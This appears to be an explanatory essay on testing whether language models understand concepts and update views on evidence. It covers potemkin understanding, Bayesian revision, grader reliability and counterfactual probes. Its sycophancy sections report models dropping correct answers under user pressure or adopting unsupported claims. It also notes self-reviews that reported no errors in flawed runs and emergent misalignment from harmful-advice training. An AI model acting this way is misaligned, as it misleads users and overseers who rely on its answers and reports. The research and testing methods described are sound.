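A general rule has many more consequences than a single fact. Someone who can define a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables should also be able to recognise one, write one and fill in a missing line. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this on seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology.

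The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed 40% of the tasks in each of two other categories, writing an example to given requirements and editing one. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme. The researchers named this "potemkin understanding" after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly fake settlements built to impress visitors.

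Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus to match. Because these answers are consistent, checking them only against each other would not reveal the mistake. If language models go wrong in less predictable ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they can use the concept.

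To test whether the models had consistent misconceptions, the researchers asked each model to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A model could be consistent and still often wrong. DeepSeek-R1, for example, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

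A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study had no human comparison and that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. Both points are fair, and they weaken the claim that no human would show this pattern. The post also objects that the researchers doubled the error rates. They did double the classification rate, to 0.55, so that guessing would score 1. But the post halves the writing and editing rates as well, which the researchers had not doubled.

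Some of the tasks are also open to question. For psychology, three experts voted on whether the author of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided the right answer, but experts could reasonably disagree about such judgements. Some of the game-theory tasks set several conditions at once, such as a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of outcomes of a certain kind. Gemini 2.0 failed all the game-theory writing tasks, but this may be more because it struggled to meet many conditions together than because it didn't know the concepts.

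*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions and asked models whether they were still correct. In "standby redundancy", for example, a spare part takes over when the main part fails, but the altered definition no longer said that the failure had to be in the main part. The versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 that reason before answering both accepted it, while simpler versions noticed the omission. The reasoning models seem to have filled in the missing words. A knowledgeable person reading quickly might do the same, so it would be better to ask whether the definition leaves anything out.

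### Other conversations and languages

A tester should ask related questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, a language model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can make the next answer match them even if it would have answered differently without them.

Translating a question is a stronger test of consistency than rewording it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares how eight models voted on the same political questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh. The 82% excludes the 42% of Romansh questions that Mistral declined to answer.

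Agreement can also come from giving the same answer to everything. Grok's answers matched across languages on 83.3% of the votes, but it voted yes only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language. At those rates, about 61% would have matched even if its answers in different languages were unrelated. GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time, so only 13% of its answers would have matched by chance. Its consistency is therefore much better evidence of a view than Grok's.

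On factual questions, answers may agree simply because they are correct. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a model that is always right is also always consistent, and proposes comparing pairs of answers separately according to whether both, one or neither is correct. Wrong answers are especially informative, because a model that gives the same wrong date for a battle in French and in German may have a mistaken view, while one that gives two different wrong dates is probably guessing.

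### Answers given in a role

A language model may say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, when asked to play Aristotle, say that the Sun orbits the Earth. An actor who did this would not be contradicting himself. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether playing such a role changes only what a model says or also what it treats as true.

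They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of a period. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. They presented one of these statements as the model's own earlier answer. In one test they then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement, to see whether the model would reason from it.

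They also trained a detector to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. On its scale, 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it | Internal shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
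| Deeper character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Harmful advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Training on the 300 answers made the model very good at playing the characters, but it rarely stood by their false beliefs or reasoned from them. When a statement was true and the character would also have believed it, the model stood by it 65% of the time. The deeper training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, and then used the character's descriptions of itself as training data. This made the model much more committed to the false beliefs.

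The last row is only roughly comparable with the others. It comes from a different experiment, on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. That experiment also used different false statements, and the shift of 0.28 is for those that denied or excused historical atrocities.

The reasoning test is the more useful of the two for finding a consistent view, because a model may drop a claim under challenge just to please the questioner. The detector may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Its readings only weakly predicted which statements the model would defend (a correlation of 0.21). Still, the model's behaviour and the detector's readings both suggest that light training in a role mostly changes what the model says. A tester who finds a contradiction between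 two roles should check whether it remains when the model answers as itself.

### When answers amount to a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for saying that a language model has beliefs, and consistency is only one of them. They are looking for something inside the model that works like a belief. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

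- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about settled facts that the model could be expected to know. Otherwise it would not help to explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
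- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing answers. If researchers alter how the model represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry", its advice about what to take out in the rain should change.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. In earlier work, they examined detectors that other researchers had trained to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. One method was over 80% accurate on common facts, but this fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". It was evidently tracking something other than truth. A detector could also be fairly coherent while tracking something else, such as what most Westerners believe.

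They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. The Dutch book therefore only measures contradictions in a model's answers, and gives the model no reason to answer sincerely.

A behavioural test can still draw on all four standards. The tester can check settled facts, look for contradictions and repeat the checks on other subjects. Whether a system uses a view is harder to test from outside, but the tester can ask a practical question that depends on the view without mentioning it. For instance, after the system has said that whales are mammals, the tester could start a new conversation and ask whether a whale trapped in a net below the surface would drown.

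## Checking whether the view changes with the evidence

A system could pass every check for consistency by repeating views that other people worked out. The articles in a good printed encyclopaedia mostly agree with one another, but their text stays the same whatever anyone discovers. Someone who holds a view for reasons changes it when the reasons change. A person who believes that whales are mammals because they breathe air and feed their calves milk would have to think again if biologists found that whales had gills and laid eggs.

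A tester can give a system new information and check whether its answers change in the right direction and by a sensible amount. If the tester invents the information for the test, nobody can have recorded the right responses in advance.

### Suppositions and evidence

A tester can use suppositions to check whether a system can draw out the consequences of an idea, and evidence to check whether it changes its mind when it should. If told "Suppose ice were denser than water", the system only has to work out what would follow, and should still answer afterwards that real ice floats. "A laboratory found that the ice in this glass is denser than water" is evidence, because the tester offers it as true, so the system has to decide whether to believe it and, if it does, which other beliefs to change. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, finds this distinction in the work of the 18th-century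 philosopher David Hume, who held that people can reason within a supposition without believing the result.

Suppose ice had a density of 1.1 g/cm³ and someone put a 180 g block of it in a glass of fresh water. The block would sink and push aside its own volume of water, which is 180 ÷ 1.1, or about 164 cm³. When the block melts, it becomes 180 cm³ of water, so the level rises as if someone had added about 16 cm³ of water. The stock answer about floating ice, that the level stays the same, would be wrong. A system that had memorised the case of ice trapped under a net, where the level falls, would also get it wrong. To check that the system is using the density, the tester can then change it to 1.25 g/cm³, which makes the rise equivalent to adding 36 cm³.

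In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder describe two ways in which language models fail questions with a counterfactual premise. A model may ignore the premise and answer from facts learned in training, or it may apply the premise too widely. Suppose a model is asked which city would be the capital of Dallas's state if Dallas were in California. To answer correctly, it has to combine the premise with the unchanged fact that Sacramento is the capital of California. A model that answers "Austin" has ignored the premise, while one that answers "Sacramento" but then also gives Sacramento as the capital of Texas has applied the premise too widely.

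Some suppositions leave too much open to have one right answer. If the tester asks the machine to suppose that ice is denser than water, the reason for the change hardly matters when the question is about a glass of water, but it matters a great deal when the question is about the history of life on Earth. Lakes might freeze from the bottom up, and sensible people could disagree about what would happen next. The tester should either state what stays the same or grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

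### Experiments with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, and changed a rule in each. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9. The method of carrying is the same, so someone who understands it should be able to adapt. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work step by step, it got 98.2% of ordinary sums right but only 38.6% of those in base 9.

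To check whether GPT-4 knew what base 9 was, the researchers gave it a number in base 9 and asked for the next one. It was right 90% of the time. They used a similar control in chess, where they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. GPT-4 always named the new starting squares correctly. But when asked whether a short series of opening moves was legal, it was right only 53.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the usual starting position. Guessing would give 50%.

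These gaps do not mean GPT-4 had only memorised answers. After seeing 16 worked examples, it got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right, so it could largely learn to apply the method. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests familiarity played a part. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite, to different degrees. They did not test people, but expected that people might also do worse in a hurry and could adapt given enough time. Their results are for models from 2023.

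In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave a harder test to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read plain descriptions of events in a world with different physics. They had to work out the rules, write them down precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. In the simplest world, a block moves at full speed the moment someone starts pulling it and stops the moment they let go. None of the models' 45 numerical predictions about this world combined the right direction with an amount taken from ordinary physics.

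In another world, everything measurable shrinks by 1% a second, from the swing of a spring to the temperature of a cup of tea. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong amount. The most common mistake was to apply the 1% loss to energy. A spring's energy depends on the square of the size of its swing, so the swing would then shrink by only about 0.5% a second. After 100 seconds, a 10 cm swing would measure about 6 cm instead of the correct 3.7 cm. A wrong amount here can therefore identify the rule that the model used, whereas in the melting-ice questions it may be only an arithmetic mistake.

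No model got through every stage in the shrinking world, and the models passed only 6 of 15 runs in each of the other two worlds, one of which followed Aristotle's physics. These pass rates probably understate what the models understood, because a single failure at any stage failed the whole run, and the models were not allowed to use words such as "energy" even to say that the idea did not apply. Asking the models to check their own work helped little. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained a mistake, the model's review reported none.

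Open questions are harder to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored whether each step in an answer led to the next and whether the answer covered the points that a good explanation needs. Its scores agreed fairly well with people's, but they measure how coherent an explanation is, not whether it is true. GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, did best, with 64.6 out of 100. Among the answers that scored below 60, the share that had drifted from the premise ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

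### How far a view should move

When a tester offers evidence as true, Bayes's rule gives a standard for how much a belief should change. Suppose a system thinks that a village well is safe with a probability of 0.80. A quick test for contamination then comes back positive. The test is unreliable, and gives a positive result for 20% of safe wells and 60% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 wells like this one, 80 would be safe, and 16 of those would test positive. The other 20 would be unsafe, and 12 of those would test positive. That makes 28 positive results, of which 16 come from safe wells, so the probability that this well is safe falls to 16/28, or about 0.57. As a formula,

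P(safe | positive) = (0.80 × 0.2) / (0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

Irrelevant information should not change the probability that the well is safe. Learning that the owner has painted the pump green should leave it at 0.80, because the paint is equally likely whether or not the well is safe. If the laboratory later reports that the positive sample came from a different well, the probability should go back from 0.57 to 0.80.

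For most real questions, nobody knows the right probabilities, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own. The model estimates how likely a claim is, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and how likely the claim is once it has the evidence. Bayes's rule then shows whether the last estimate fits the others. The method works even for moral questions with no agreed answer, but it only checks whether a model follows its own estimates. For example, a model that estimates that safe and unsafe wells test positive equally often would pass the check by ignoring the test result.

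In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out a standard for revising beliefs that have no probabilities attached. Their main idea was that people should give up no more of their beliefs than new information requires. If the information is compatible with what someone already believes, they add it and whatever follows from it. If it contradicts their beliefs, they first give up enough of them to remove the contradiction and then add it.

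Suppose a system believes that a floating block is pure ice, that the water around it is fresh, that none has leaked out, and that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. It therefore expects the level to stay the same when the ice melts. The tester then reports that the level fell. The system has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. It makes sense to suspect a leak or a stone in the ice, because giving up the principle about floating objects would affect far more than one glass of water. The tester can ask about a boat to check whether the system has kept the principle, since its answer there should not have changed.

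Wilie and colleagues created a test of this kind for language models in *Belief Revision* (2024). It checks whether a model drops a conclusion when new information undermines it and keeps the conclusion otherwise. For example, suppose Anna goes to the library whenever she has an essay to write, and she has one today. The model should conclude that she will go to the library. It should drop that conclusion if told that the library is closed, but not if told that she also goes there to read the papers. Including both kinds of information exposes a model that changes its answer whenever it is given new information.

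### Probes for revision, capitulation and stubbornness

Revision is a change of view that follows the strength of the evidence. Capitulation is a change caused by pressure or disagreement that carries no evidence, and a stubborn system does not change its view at all. To tell these apart, the tester can start several separate conversations about the same well and add a different new message to each. The table assumes that the system starts at 0.80. The laboratory test in the second row is more reliable than the quick test. It gives a positive result for 90% of unsafe wells and 2% of safe ones.

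| New message | Revision | Stubbornness | Capitulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quick test was positive | 0.57 | 0.80 | Falls |
| The laboratory test was positive | 0.08 | 0.80 | Falls, perhaps no further than for the quick test |
| The quick test was negative | 0.89 | 0.80 | Rises |
| The quick test was positive, but the sample came from another well | 0.80 | 0.80 | Depends on what the tester seems to want |
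| The pump is green, so the well can't be safe | 0.80 | 0.80 | Falls |
| "I don't think so. Are you sure?" | 0.80 | 0.80 | Falls |

The last three rows cannot distinguish a system that revises its view when the evidence changes from a stubborn one, so a tester who only challenged the system's answers would give a stubborn system full marks. The first three rows are poor at detecting a system that always goes along with the tester, because such a system also changes its view in the right direction when the tester has good evidence.

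*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) likewise sets two conditions for a model that does not just try to please. The model's answer must stay the same however much authority a speaker claims, and it must change when the relevant evidence changes. The paper points out that a model can meet the first while ignoring the evidence. But the second requires only that the answer change, so a model that became more confident in the well after a positive test would still meet it. The tester also needs to check the direction and size of the change.

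If the tester states all the probabilities, a short program with no information about wells could get the first three rows right by applying Bayes's rule. It is better to describe the evidence in words. The tester might say that a neighbour's dog drank from the well and fell ill, and in another conversation that the dog fell ill but drinks only rainwater. Neither case has an exact right answer, but the first report should lower the estimate and the second should barely change it. To tell the two cases apart, the system has to understand how the dog's illness bears on the water.

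Disagreement can also be evidence, since a chemist who doubts that the well is safe may know something. Atwell and colleagues therefore compare how far a model's answer shifts when an opinion comes from the user and when the same opinion comes from an unnamed third person. Any extra shift for the user is a sign of a bias towards agreeing with the user. They found such shifts in the models they tested. If a model's answers usually shift too little, this bias can accidentally bring them closer to what Bayes's rule requires.

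### How language models respond to disagreement

Researchers call a language model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy". *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues, in an early systematic study, traced this tendency partly to training on people's ratings of answers. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so this training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

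In the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023), models answered questions and were then challenged on their answers. Their accuracy fell on average, and the most damaging wording of the challenge reduced it almost three times as much as the least damaging one. A system that responded only to evidence would not be affected so heavily by the wording of an objection. But the models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, which suggests they changed more readily when they were less sure.

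Ma and colleagues tested pressure and evidence separately on four small open-weight models. When a model answered correctly, they replied that they thought a particular wrong answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. They also presented the note's contents as the user's own opinion.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same content from the user |
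|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they used a note to correct wrong ones. Qwen3 8B gave up right answers much less often and made almost as many corrections as the others. All four models made fewer corrections when the same information came from the user instead of a note, so trying to please the user was not the only reason they changed their answers.

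Correcting an answer after reading a note may not show much understanding. In the arithmetic questions, the note was a full worked solution, so a model could get the right answer by copying it. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 80% of its wrong answers to those questions, but only 16% of its wrong answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions. None of the notes was deliberately misleading. A tester would need to include misleading notes to find out whether the models were weighing the evidence or just accepting it.

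Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its answers from reference notes also fell, by 53.7 points. Training for both abilities together worked better, but each of the four models still had at least one set of questions on which the two did not both improve.

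*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar pattern in much stronger models. It compared how often each model adopted a suggested answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half of the questions, the suggestion corrected the model's wrong first answer, and for the rest it was a wrong answer to a question the model had first answered correctly. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

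A test that used only the user's suggestions would rank Opus 5 far ahead, but Opus 5 also rejected nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 accepted most suggestions whether or not they had any support. When the researchers told the models not to give in to users, the models also became less willing to follow trustworthy sources.

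The models took some account of reliability. They were more likely to adopt an answer from a source with a better record, and when the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, they followed the source more often. They were also more likely to follow an unsupported claim when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify.

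Shapira and colleagues argue that testers should judge a change of answer by the evidence the system had at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. A doctor who trusts a normally reliable test has acted reasonably even if the result turns out to be wrong. By the same standard, it may be reasonable for a system to keep its answer when a reliable source disagrees. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees with the system. If the system was 95% sure, its confidence should fall to 68%, and it should keep its answer. If it was only 80% sure, its confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch. A tester who records only the chosen answer would miss the large drop in confidence in the first case, so it is better to ask for a probability as well.

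### Explanations that predict other answers

A system that changes its answer can explain why, but the explanation may be as easy to memorise or invent as the answer. The tester can check the explanation by using it to predict the system's answer to a new question. Suppose a system is asked what happens to the water level when ice floating in fresh water melts. It answers that the level stays the same because the melted ice takes up exactly the space of the water it pushed aside, and adds that this depends on the water's density. A reader of that explanation would expect a different answer for salt water. If the system gives the same answer, its explanation did not describe how it reaches its answers.

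Chen and colleagues named this property "counterfactual simulatability" in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and proposed two measures of it. Generality measures how far an explanation helps people predict the system's answers to other questions, and precision measures how often those predictions are right. "Because of physics" has little generality, since it doesn't help people predict the system's answer about salt water.

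People can often predict a model's answer without an explanation because they know the subject. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) allows for this by asking for two predictions. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. The predictor then sees the explanation and predicts again. Only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two stages with both people and language models as predictors.

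Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to give explanations that pass this test. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and predicted what it would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was right, the training made similar reasoning more likely. Hase and Potts wanted the model's reasoning to show when it had followed a hint, and were not trying to stop it from following hints.

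The training made it much easier to tell whether a hint had affected the answer. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score for detecting real influence while avoiding false alarms rose by 35 points out of 100. For more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The training also did not help with hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, so the model seems mainly to have learnt to report one kind of influence.

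A system's explanation can also match its answers when both are wrong, as with the student who is mistaken about the syllables in a haiku, so the tester has to check whether the explanation is correct. When a system gives in to disagreement, the match can be informative on its own, because the explanation "I changed my answer because you disagreed" identifies the cause.

### Refusing a premise and giving in under pressure

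A system may be right to reject what the tester says. Suppose it knows that ice floats and is 99.99% sure that ice is less dense than water, then hears the opposite from a source that is right 95% of the time. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should fall only to 99.8%, so a tester who counted this as stubbornness would be penalising good judgement. The test works better on matters where the system has no strong view already, such as an invented well.

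This defence does not cover suppositions, because nobody has to believe them. A system that replies "But ice is less dense than water" to a supposition may have misread it as a claim, so the tester should repeat the question and say that the premise is imaginary. If the system still declines, the tester has learnt nothing about whether it could work out the consequences. Wu and colleagues' control questions show whether a system has at least taken in the altered rule.

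Changing an answer also does not show that there was no belief behind it. A witness who gives in to a bullying lawyer may still believe what they said first. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, models followed users' false claims about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. This makes politeness a less likely explanation for those models' answers, though it does not show what they believed. Revising an answer well does not prove belief either. Wu argues that reaching the correct probabilities is not enough, and Atwell and colleagues treat a model's estimates only as commitments in its behaviour.

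A tester can still check whether a change in one answer carries over to related advice. After a system has given in and said that the well is unsafe, the tester can mention in the same conversation that a family beside it needs drinking water tonight, and ask what they should do. If the system tells them to use the well, it has changed its answer to one question but not the view behind its advice. This test wouldn't work in a new conversation, because a language model without stored notes would have no record of the challenge and would probably return to its first answer.

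## Scoring the answers and deciding what they support

Suppose a system correctly answers 17 of 20 questions about floating and melting ice. What this score shows depends on what each rival explanation predicted, who marked the answers and how similar the questions are to one another. The tester should settle all of this before seeing the answers.

### Predictions and a pass mark

Suppose the tester expects a system that understands the subject to get 90% of the probes right, and one that relies on a cue in the wording to get 60%. A right answer is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as likely from a system that understands. A wrong answer is 0.4/0.1, or 4, times as likely from one that relies on the cue. If the probes are independent, the tester can multiply these figures together. For 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones,

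1.5^17 / 4^3 = 985 / 64 ≈ 15.

A score of 17 right and 3 wrong gives a likelihood ratio of about 15 to 1 in favour of understanding. With 14 right and 6 wrong, the ratio is about 14 to 1 in favour of the cue. Scores in between decide very little, since 16 right favours understanding by only 2.6 to 1 and 15 right favours the cue by 2.3 to 1.

The probability that the system understands depends on both the ratio and how likely the tester thought understanding was before the test. If an earlier version relied on the cue, the tester might have started out thinking that reliance on the cue was five times as likely as understanding. A score of 17 would then make understanding only about three times as likely as reliance on the cue.

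The same predictions help set a pass mark. If the mark is 17 out of 20, a system that understands will still fail 13% of the time, and one that relies on the cue will pass 1.6% of the time. With 40 probes and a mark of 32, these chances fall to 1.5% and 0.6%.

The tester also needs a rule for answers that are neither right nor wrong. Suppose a system gives 15 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and declines to answer 3 questions. The result favours the cue explanation by 2.3 to 1 if the tester counts refusals as wrong, but favours understanding by 27 to 1 if the tester leaves them out.

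The instructions and settings given to a language model leave still more room for choice. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried 11 set-ups on two tasks with known right results. In one task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of scientific reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available, so a set-up that found more than a few AI reviews was producing a false result. In 73.9% of these cases, the same set-up did not produce the false result on the next model released, compared with 72.7% for the other task.

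Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers publish their plan and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This protects well against a test that works on only one model, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge an existing model. That tester can practise on other models and save the final probes until the plan is fixed.

### Explanations left off the list

A likelihood ratio compares only the explanations the tester includes. Suppose the system had memorised many of the probes, and recall predicts a score of 85%. A score of 17 out of 20 then fits recall slightly better than understanding, by about 1.3 to 1. A tester who hadn't considered recall would still calculate 15 to 1 in favour of understanding.

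The ratio can also favour an explanation that fits the results badly. A score of 5 out of 20 favours the cue over understanding by about 141 million to 1, but a system relying on the cue would score that low only about once in 600 tests. Some other explanation is more likely, for example that the system misread the instructions.

### Testing people on the same probes

The predictions of 90% and 60% should be based on evidence. Experts in the subject can take the test to supply the higher figure, and people who see only the cue can supply the lower one. If the experts averaged 80%, a score of 14 would favour the cue by only 1.1 to 1, instead of 14 to 1. A probe that most experts fail is probably unclear or has the wrong answer in the key.

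Whether people or models appear to do better can depend on how the people were tested. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a study that had found language models worse than people at understanding short statements. In one puzzle, Mary had kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question was whether Mary was kissed. Half of the 120 new participants could look back at the statements while answering, and they got 85.2% right. The other half could not, and they got 73.0% right. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 81%, between the two groups.

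Goldberg and colleagues consider a single reading the more natural test of comprehension. But a language model has the entire text in its input when it answers, so the people who could look back at the text seem the fairer comparison. Comparisons can also be unfair to the machine because, as Van Duijn and colleagues note, people may get instructions and practice questions while models get neither. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks testers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use.

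### Who marks the answers

Anyone can check whether a system said that the water level rises. Marking its explanation takes judgement, so at least two people should mark a sample of the answers independently, without knowing which came from a machine.

The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading. Suppose each grader marks 90% of the answers correct. Even if they marked at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

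κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two graders agreed on 91% of the answers, kappa would be 0.09/0.18, or only 0.5.

Many researchers now use language models as graders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such models in about 541,000 judgments. In one set, experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, and a model that agreed with the experts 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that correction cannot explain the whole difference. If "first is better", "second is better" and "tie" were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, so the models' handling of ties may explain much of the rest.

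A grader can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it judged a pair of answers again, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order, repeating the judgments at least three times and checking the grader on two different sets of answers.

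A strict grader can make a system that understands look as if it doesn't. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, while a model grader accepted 62.1%, sometimes rejecting answers that were correct but not specific enough. It accepted 85% of the answers that people thought right and 3% of those they thought wrong. If it graded the ice probes at the same rates, a system that got 90% right would score about 77% on average, or 15 out of 20, which slightly favours the cue explanation. A tester who has measured these error rates can correct for them by lowering the predictions from 90% to 77% and from 60% to 52%.

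Other graders are too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model graders with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. When only two of the four had to approve, the panel approved 16 answers that this clinician had rejected. Requiring all four to approve roughly halved that number, but adding graders helps less if they share the same bias.

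It is reasonable to expect a model grader to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The graders in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) met this standard. On whether an answer was memorised, for instance, the model's kappa with the experts was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The standard is less useful when the experts themselves disagree. In *BenGER* (2026), the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same German legal answer differed by 23.9 points on average. The correlation between a model grader's marks and the reviewers' marks for whether the result was correct also fell from 0.76 to 0.62 when a language model had written the answer. Testers should therefore check a grader on answers like those it will mark.

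Because experts disagree, it is also important to say which human verdict a grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### Repeated questions and variants

Because language models choose their words partly at random, a tester should ask each question more than once. Repetition shows how stable an answer is, but it is a poor substitute for more questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model solved all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. The models ran at a setting that makes answers less random than usual, so repetition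 may help more at settings with more randomness. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with two or three runs.

Right answers to variants of the same question are usually not independent evidence. Suppose the tester describes the same block of ice, with a stone inside, in 20 ways and gets 20 right answers, each of which alone would favour understanding by 1.5 to 1. If the answers were independent, together they would favour understanding by 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. But a system that gets one version right will probably get the others right too, even if it has only memorised that a stone makes the level fall. If the answers always agree, the tester has in effect asked one question, and the ratio is only 1.5 to 1.

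Most cases fall between these extremes. If a test has *n* questions in equal groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 variants of one question are about as informative as 1.9 independent questions, and four questions with five variants each are about as informative as 6.7.

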